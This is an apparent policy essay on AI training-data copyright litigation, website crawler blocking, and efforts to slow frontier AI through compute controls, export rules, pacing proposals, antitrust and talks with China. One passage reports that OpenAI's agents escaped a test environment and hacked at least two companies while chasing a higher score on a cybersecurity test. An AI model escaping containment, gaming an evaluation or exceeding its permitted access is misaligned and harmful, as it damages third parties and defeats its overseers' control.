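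In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She wrote that Westlaw's headnotes were creative enough for copyright protection, and that ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose, competing directly with Westlaw, from which some law firms had switched. She also noted that ROSS's program was not generative, since it could only find passages in existing opinions.

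That difference limits what the ruling means for language models. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the rights holders' group Copyright Alliance, Madigan expects the court's reasoning to apply to these models too. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court should not have protected the headnotes at all and that its decision damaged fair use. The ruling poses a greater threat to a developer that trains on one publisher's work to replace that publisher than to one that trains on work from many sources.

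ROSS could not afford the lawsuit and stopped operating in early 2021, more than five years before the appeals court ruled. It had copied very little text by the standards of language models. The lower court's decision covered 2,243 headnotes, whereas Anthropic, which is still in business, took millions of whole books.

### Whether lost licence fees count

American judges disagree most about the fourth factor of fair use, the effect on the market, but Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count the licence fee an author loses when a developer trains on a book without paying. Any unpaid copying deprives the owner of a possible fee, so counting it would assume that the owner was entitled to one, which is what the court has to decide.

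*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* (2025), a commentary published on the law professor Matthew Sag's website, explains that the lower court in ROSS gave heavy weight to harm in a market for legal training data. The federal appeals court that covers New York took a similar approach in 1994, when it ruled against the oil company Texaco for photocopying journal articles. It counted the lost licence fees as harm because publishers had by then set up a convenient way to buy licences.

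The Copyright Alliance (2026) cites the Texaco case in a brief supporting authors and publishers against OpenAI, and lists deals to show that a market for training licences now exists. The deals range from the Associated Press's agreement with OpenAI in July 2023 to a Princeton University Press partnership in August 2026, and include one between The New York Times and Amazon. By this argument, every licence that a developer signs makes it harder for all developers to defend unlicensed copying. Developers could reply that many of the deals also cover showing articles to users, so they do not prove that anyone would pay for training rights alone.

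### European courts and pending cases

In November 2025, two European courts reached different conclusions about whether an AI model stores the works it was trained on. A Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed the rights of German songwriters because its models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs and could reproduce them in response to simple prompts. The exception for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI because it covers copying for analysis but not storing the work in a model. In the Getty case, an English judge decided that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs because it did not store them.

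The two cases involved different laws, and song lyrics are much easier to memorise than millions of photographs. Lower courts decided both. But the difference between the rulings matters to a developer that trains abroad, because if a model itself contains copies, copyright owners can object wherever the developer sells it, and the place of training no longer protects the developer.

In Hamburg, a photographer sued LAION, the group that compiled the list of pictures used to train Stable Diffusion. An appeals court ruled for LAION in December 2025. The website's terms had forbidden automated copying, but only in ordinary prose, which the court did not consider machine-readable in 2021. Many owners' objections from those years may therefore have had no legal effect.

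The most important pending American case combines a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those by The New York Times and the Authors Guild. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that both sides asked the judge in September to rule on fair use without a trial, and that 56 outside briefs followed. The American government supports fair use, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, thinks training was probably fair, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in a chatbot's answers probably is not.

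OpenAI also says its models rarely reproduce articles. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. This answers the claim that people use ChatGPT to read the Times for free, but it doesn't address Chhabria's worry about dilution, since a model can compete with a writer without repeating a sentence.

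The publishers say OpenAI infringed 10.8 million works. If they win, damages at the usual minimum of $750 per work would come to $8.1 billion, though a court might count a whole newspaper issue as one work and award far less.

Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. Anthropic argues that it trained on the lyrics along with billions of other works and had no particular need for them (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). The publishers reply that this defeats Anthropic's defence, because a company that didn't need the lyrics had no good reason to copy them (PayAuthors, *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics*, 2026). Developers tell governments that they cannot do without copyrighted work as a whole, but they argue in court that any one owner's work hardly matters. Both claims can be true, and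 together they explain why a single owner has so little bargaining power.

The judge in that case seemed open to fair use at one October hearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing, the judge called Anthropic's arguments "slippery", as Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports. As of 5 November, American courts had not settled whether developers may train on copyrighted work, according to Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

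### What developers changed

The clearest change is in how developers get books. Anthropic's staff had grown wary of pirated books for legal reasons, according to evidence in the Bartz case. The company hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project in early 2024 and began buying printed copies in bulk. This was over a year before Alsup ruled, so the risk of losing in court was enough to change the company's behaviour.

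Developers have also signed licences, mostly with large publishers. News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. These deals give a developer clean copies and new articles and remove a potential opponent in court, so the price is a poor guide to what the text is worth for training.

Two other changes have less to do with the law. Developers increasingly train on synthetic data (text written by a model) because good human text is scarce and they can produce exercises with checkable answers. They also use distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples produced with its R1 model to improve smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. The stronger model usually learned from scraped text, so the new model still depends on that text indirectly, and the original owners will find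 the copying harder to trace.

Lawsuits have changed where developers get some of their text but have not reduced the amount they use. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in 2020. Meta used up to 1.4 trillion for Llama 1 in 2023 and about 15 trillion for Llama 3.1 in 2024, when authors were already suing it. Alibaba and Microsoft have since used 30 trillion or more.

Developers have often become less open about their sources. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found that disclosure fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. In its paper on Llama 1, for example, Meta named the data sources and gave the share of each. One source was Books3, a collection that turned out to contain pirated books, and authors cited the paper when they sued. In later reports, Meta described its data processing in more detail but did not name the sources in the same way.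 The audit included 27 releases whose developers shared the weights but little of the training data or code. Developers stated how much data they used for 23 of these releases, but adequately explained how they had acquired it for only five.

The audit cannot show why disclosure fell. Competition may be one reason, but copyright suits also clearly discourage disclosure, since an owner needs to know about the copying before suing over it. California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, which could offset the incentive to stay silent if the summaries are specific enough for owners to recognise their own work.

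### Closing sites to crawlers

Website owners responded faster than the courts did. For *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues studied 14,000 web domains and measured restrictions on C4, the cleaned Common Crawl text that Google made for its T5 models. Within about a year, sites that supplied 5 percent of C4's tokens had used robots.txt to block AI crawlers completely. Among tokens from the most important and actively maintained sites, the figure was 28 percent. Terms of service restricted crawling on sites that supplied 45 percent of all the tokens.

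Restrictions have kept spreading, especially in news. The Reuters Institute found that 48 percent of the most widely used news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers at the end of 2023. Two years later, the software company BuzzStream found that 79 percent of 100 leading British and American news sites blocked at least one crawler that collects training data. Because the samples differ, the two figures are better evidence that blocking increased than of how fast it increased.

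Whether blocking works depends on who runs the crawler. In a Duke University experiment by Kim and colleagues, one version of robots.txt barred most bots from all but one part of a website, and a stricter version barred access to the whole site. The table shows the share of each crawler's requests that complied.

| Crawler | Operator | Promises to obey | One part open | Everything closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
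| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0% | 3% |

Across all categories of bots, average compliance with the complete ban was 26 percent. Headless browsers, which load pages like an ordinary visitor but don't display them, complied least, at 1 percent. Even allowing for impostors, the pattern makes sense, because OpenAI and Anthropic have to think about their reputations and lawsuits in a way that an anonymous scraper doesn't. A developer whose own crawler obeys every ban can also get the same pages from someone else's copy.

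Newer tools can block crawlers without their operators' cooperation. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites. It also started testing a payment system in which a crawler that requests a page receives a price instead. If the crawler repeats the request with an agreement to pay, Cloudflare delivers the page, charges the crawler's operator and passes the money to the site's owner. Crawlers have to prove their identity with a digital signature, which makes impersonation harder.

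A payment system like this could make it practical to ask small websites for permission, since nobody has to negotiate a contract. But scrapers that pass as human visitors pay nothing. Google uses the same crawler for its search results and the AI summaries above them, so few sites will block it and risk losing search traffic. The system also can't charge for the years of pages that developers already have.

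### A changed practice or a late bill

On the more hopeful reading, the law has already changed some practices that developers called unavoidable. Anthropic stopped collecting pirated books and bought legal copies, large developers pay some publishers, and several keep their crawlers away from sites that object. Their models kept improving, so the practices they gave up were clearly not essential. But developers still copy pages without asking most of the people they belong to, a practice OpenAI had said it could not do without.

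The less hopeful reading is that courts only made developers pay after the models had been built, and that only rich companies could afford to. Much of this is true. Anthropic paid from new investment, while ROSS closed before it got a final ruling. A startup today has to buy books, obey restrictions on far more websites and perhaps match News Corp's price, none of which OpenAI had to do for GPT-3. The licence money also goes mainly to large publishers, much as it went to record companies in music.

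The law had the most effect where developers had a cheap legal alternative. Suppose it costs $20 to buy and scan a used book. If a pirated copy may lead to a $3,000 payment, piracy costs more on average once the chance of having to pay exceeds 0.7 percent. Anthropic didn't need new technology to switch from pirating books to buying them. The competition view predicts this switch, since the expected penalty was much larger than the saving.

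Developers have less reason to get permission for ordinary web pages, because few owners have enough at stake to sue and no American court has yet ruled that training on such pages is illegal. A judgment against OpenAI in New York would make it more expensive to use data without permission, and systems like Cloudflare's could make it cheaper to ask. Either would lead more developers to get permission, but a large judgment without a cheap way to get permission would mostly help the companies that can afford to settle.

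## Whether governments and agreements can slow or steer scaling

Developers got most of their training text because anyone can copy a web page at almost no cost. Nobody can copy a chip that way, so people who want to slow or redirect frontier AI usually start with compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make compute easier to govern than data or algorithms:

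- Detectability: large data centres are hard to hide, partly because they use so much power. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, cooling included, 100,000 chips use as much electricity as roughly 125,000 American homes.
- Excludability: a seller can refuse to deliver a chip, but keeping people away from a data set or an algorithm is much harder.
- Quantifiability: inspectors can count chips and operations, so a law can set a threshold.
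- Concentrated supply: a few companies dominate chip design, chip manufacture and the machines that print the circuits.

The high cost of the largest training runs also makes them easier to regulate. A threshold set near their size affects only a handful of rich companies, whereas a rule about scraping has to apply to anyone with a server.

### What weakens control of compute

Training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, and more efficient methods triple what developers can do with it annually, by the lowest estimate Peter Barnett cites. Together, these gains multiply "effective compute" by 13.5 each year. If governments froze the size of the largest training runs, effective compute would still triple annually. On a logarithmic scale, progress would continue at ln 3 / ln 13.5, or about 42 percent, of its former pace. With the highest estimate he cites, a sixtyfold efficiency gain a year,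 it would continue at 73 percent. Both percentages are probably too high, because a freeze would also slow researchers, who need chips to test new methods.

People also get around limits on chip sales. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country without importing them.

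Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, also saves a developer some compute. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Officials who support chip controls have a reason to prefer the first explanation, since the alternative is that China can catch up without copying.

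Chinese developers lag somewhat behind American ones. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model does about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models did six or seven months earlier. Chip controls could explain this lag, but so could the American companies' larger budgets and earlier start.

### Chips rented abroad

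A new American rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power took effect on 19 November 2026. Owners of data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies now need licences for advanced AI chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources cited by The Business Times say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses remote access entirely.

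That would be a large effect, but so far it is only a forecast. The rule was two weeks old in early December, too new to have visibly delayed any model, and Moonshot may keep some access through licences or data centres whose operators ignore the rule. Even if the forecast is right, the rule would mainly change how far behind Chinese developers are, and it does not limit how many chips American companies can use.

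### Two models withdrawn in June

The American government has also restricted finished models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about the company's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could give access to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic disabled both models, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality.

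The department soon let selected partners use the models again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing them, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had restored access worldwide by 1 July.

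The episode showed that a government can take a frontier model off the market almost immediately without passing a law, but not that doing so slows scaling. Customers lost access for a few weeks, but the evaluation group METR later estimated that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year that included the suspension as they had before.

The episode may still have a lasting effect on how companies release models. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and a June executive order set up a "voluntary framework" that gives officials up to 30 days with a model before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that together these amount to licensing in practice. If so, the licensing is arbitrary. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official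 in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the letter to Anthropic and that none had needed to. A later administration could easily drop such a system.

### Votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The developers' only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

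These votes restrict construction in particular places. Nobody has shown that they reduce the country's total compute, and a company that one town refuses can build in another town or abroad. The votes will probably make sites scarcer and construction slower, much as opposition slowed American nuclear power. But the voters mostly objected to electricity bills, water use and air pollution. A company that brings its own clean power and pays the town well could meet those objections and still train the same model.

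### Calls to pace the frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI developers published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked Washington to help build the tools for slowing AI development if it becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Willison 2026).

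A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In September Amodei went further and called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, developers in democracies would agree to limit the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would seek an agreement with China. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed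 the call.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside tests and admit evaluators, and the government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This rule targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. Amodei still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

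Anthropic has voluntarily begun a weaker version of the proposed law's waiting period. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones, and it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*.

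How much the wait slows development depends on its length. If a company takes 120 days to build each model with the help of the previous one, a 14-day wait lengthens that cycle by at most 12 percent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by at most 50 to 75 percent. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model in the meantime. Anthropic can also abandon its wait whenever it likes, as it abandoned its earlier promise to pause.

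### What the critics say

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He means that established companies are shaping the rules to protect themselves from competitors. The charge has some merit for the required assessments and evaluators, which cost a small developer proportionally more than a large one. It does not fit the waiting period well, which would mostly delay the leading company and give the others time to catch up.

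Parekh writes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement. Investors may have thought that a six-week delay would cost little or that new rules would hurt Anthropic's rivals more.

Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, so he does not want the industry to police itself, especially with the winning company in charge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but shares the objection that Anthropic makes its rivals race harder by leading the field, and thinks its safety standards are still far too low.

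The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American for *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, because even without China, "Elon Musk would never slow down". Musk later welcomed Amodei's September proposal, but that does not refute Giansiracusa, because a company can endorse a slowdown without delaying a model.

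### Three bills in Congress

Congress had three major proposals for frontier AI by 4 December 2026, and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes how they differ:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
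- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Of the three, the SAFE AI Act deals most directly with scaling. A rule that applied only at release would still let a developer use an unreleased model internally, where it could help build the next one. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, the largest training runs will use more than nine times as much compute by then.

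### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may delay its own model for any reason, but if several companies agree to delay theirs, customers wait longer for better products, and a court could treat the agreement much like one among factories to cut production. In the two-company game, each company does better when both hold back, but a promise to do so may be illegal even if it would make the public safer.

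Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press.

The subscribers have a difficult case because several executives can publicly support the same idea without having agreed to anything, and American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for legislation. But even a weak suit gives lawyers a reason to keep rivals from discussing the specific dates or training limits that a useful agreement would have to include. In November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued many of the same companies for the opposite reason, asking a California court to block further development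 of the most advanced models.

Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, since companies could use safety talks to fix prices or shut out newcomers. Legislation would avoid most of this problem, because a company that waits 60 days to comply with the law has not made an agreement with anyone. It also knows that its American rivals must wait too.

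### Talks with China

American rules do not bind Chinese developers, so supporters of a slowdown have to explain why China would not take the lead. One answer is that American companies are far enough ahead to give up some of their lead. If Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, as the cybersecurity scores suggest, American companies could wait 60 to 90 days once and stay ahead. If they waited that long for every new model and Chinese companies did not, the lead would be gone after two to four models. Restrictions on chips could make the lead last longer.

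The alternative is an agreement. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China, in its account, referred to keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders accepted that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included this.

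So far the talks have produced ways to communicate but no limit on training. A channel for reporting incidents can still be useful, because a government that knows what caused an accident is less likely to mistake it for an attack. A limit on training would need much more, including a way for each country to check how the other was using its data centres.

Chip controls make such an agreement easier by giving China something to bargain for, but also harder, because China is unlikely to accept a limit that keeps it behind the United States. The Baruch Plan for atomic energy had the same weakness. China is also preparing its own controls, and in October it proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, although the draft exempts technology that is already public and the government expects most exports to remain unrestricted.

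### When AI speeds up AI research

The strongest determinist argument against all these measures is that AI has begun to accelerate AI research. A company that gets ahead can use its better model to speed up its own research, so the reward for racing grows while people are trying to agree on restraint.

The best evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The main measure, an index of benchmark scores, grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

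Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this implies for researchers. She works at METR but did not take part in the study. The argument goes like this:

1. Effective compute grows because companies use more chips and because researchers find more efficient methods. METR found that faster growth in chips did not cause the acceleration, so the methods must account for it.
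2. If both sources used to contribute equally, total growth was 1 + 1 = 2. To double it to 4 with chip growth unchanged, methods must improve three times as fast, since 1 + 3 = 4. If methods used to contribute more than chips did, a smaller increase is enough, and Cotra uses a range of two to three.
3. Finding better methods takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so it takes four to nine times as much labour to go two to three times as fast.
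4. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about twelve, close to Cotra's figure, though people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Cotra stresses that her figure is very uncertain.

When progress speeds up, a lead of the same number of months puts a company further ahead. Suppose two companies each advance one unit a month, one is three units ahead, and reaching a certain level doubles a company's speed. The leader reaches that level three months early and gains six units in those months while the follower gains three, so its lead grows from three units to six. Once the follower also speeds up, the lead stays at six units, which is still only three months. A six-week delay now also sets the leader back twice as far as it would have before.

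There are good reasons to doubt that the whole industry has reached this point. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Outsiders also cannot check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

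By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind in October, although AI had automated some parts of the research. According to Decrypt, about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company credited its new model's unusually high score to more compute and investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Epoch AI tried to test the matter directly, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early evidence that AI cannot yet automate this work. That does not contradict METR, since AI can speed up researchers long before it can replace them.

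Public scores do not show the growing lead that Anthropic's models should have if the company alone had doubled its pace. According to Mantell and Stewart, in October one of its models shared the top place on Epoch AI's capabilities index with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and another tied with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic may have stronger models that it has not released, or its rivals may have accelerated too.

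The determinist argument is therefore strong on incentives but weaker on their consequences. Acceleration raises the reward for racing, but it also raises the danger of losing control, which is why the heads of several competing companies asked for a slowdown in 2026 and not in 2020. Acceleration may also make it easier to slow development by limiting compute. AI researchers, unlike human ones, cannot think without chips, so a limit on chips would restrict the labour that is causing the acceleration. The danger for governments is mostly that they will act too slowly. If Anthropic's doubled pace continues, AI will progress as much during an 18-month wait for a new law as it previously did in three years.

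### What would count as changing the course of AI

A law or agreement changes AI development if it has a lasting effect on the pace, order or form of what people build. A delay that developers soon make up does not count, nor does one company's pause if the others carry on.

| | What would count | What to measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pace** | The best models across the industry improve more slowly for years | Compute in the largest training runs, and ability scores per year, against a forecast made beforehand | Companies keep their best models private |
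| **Order** | Defences arrive before the abilities they protect against, or a different country or company leads | The lag between leaders and followers, and the time between finding a danger and fixing it | Lags differ between fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics |
| **Form** | Developers use different data, safeguards or ways of giving access | Audits of training data, release terms and the share of compute spent on safety | Companies decide what auditors can see |

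Compute is the easiest of these to measure, but it becomes a poorer guide to ability as methods improve. Measuring ability directly is getting harder, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say of METR's own tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best models also already answer almost everything correctly on many benchmarks, so a real slowdown can look the same as a test that has become too easy.

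Outside evaluators could solve part of the problem, but METR's work at Anthropic shows that their access can depend on the company's cooperation. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic let METR see a great deal, then dropped a planned check of how the company divides its compute between safety and improving capabilities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by July. Under a pacing law, a disagreement like that could decide whether a company has to stop, so the evaluator would need a legal right to the evidence.

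The November rule on rented chips offers an unusually clear test because someone forecast its effect in advance. If Moonshot has been putting out major releases about every six months, the next one after October's Kimi K3.1 Pro would be due around April 2027. A release then would suggest that the rule did little or that Moonshot kept its access to the chips. A gap lasting until late 2027 would support the forecast, provided that other Chinese developers who rented chips abroad also slowed down and those who did not rent them kept their pace.
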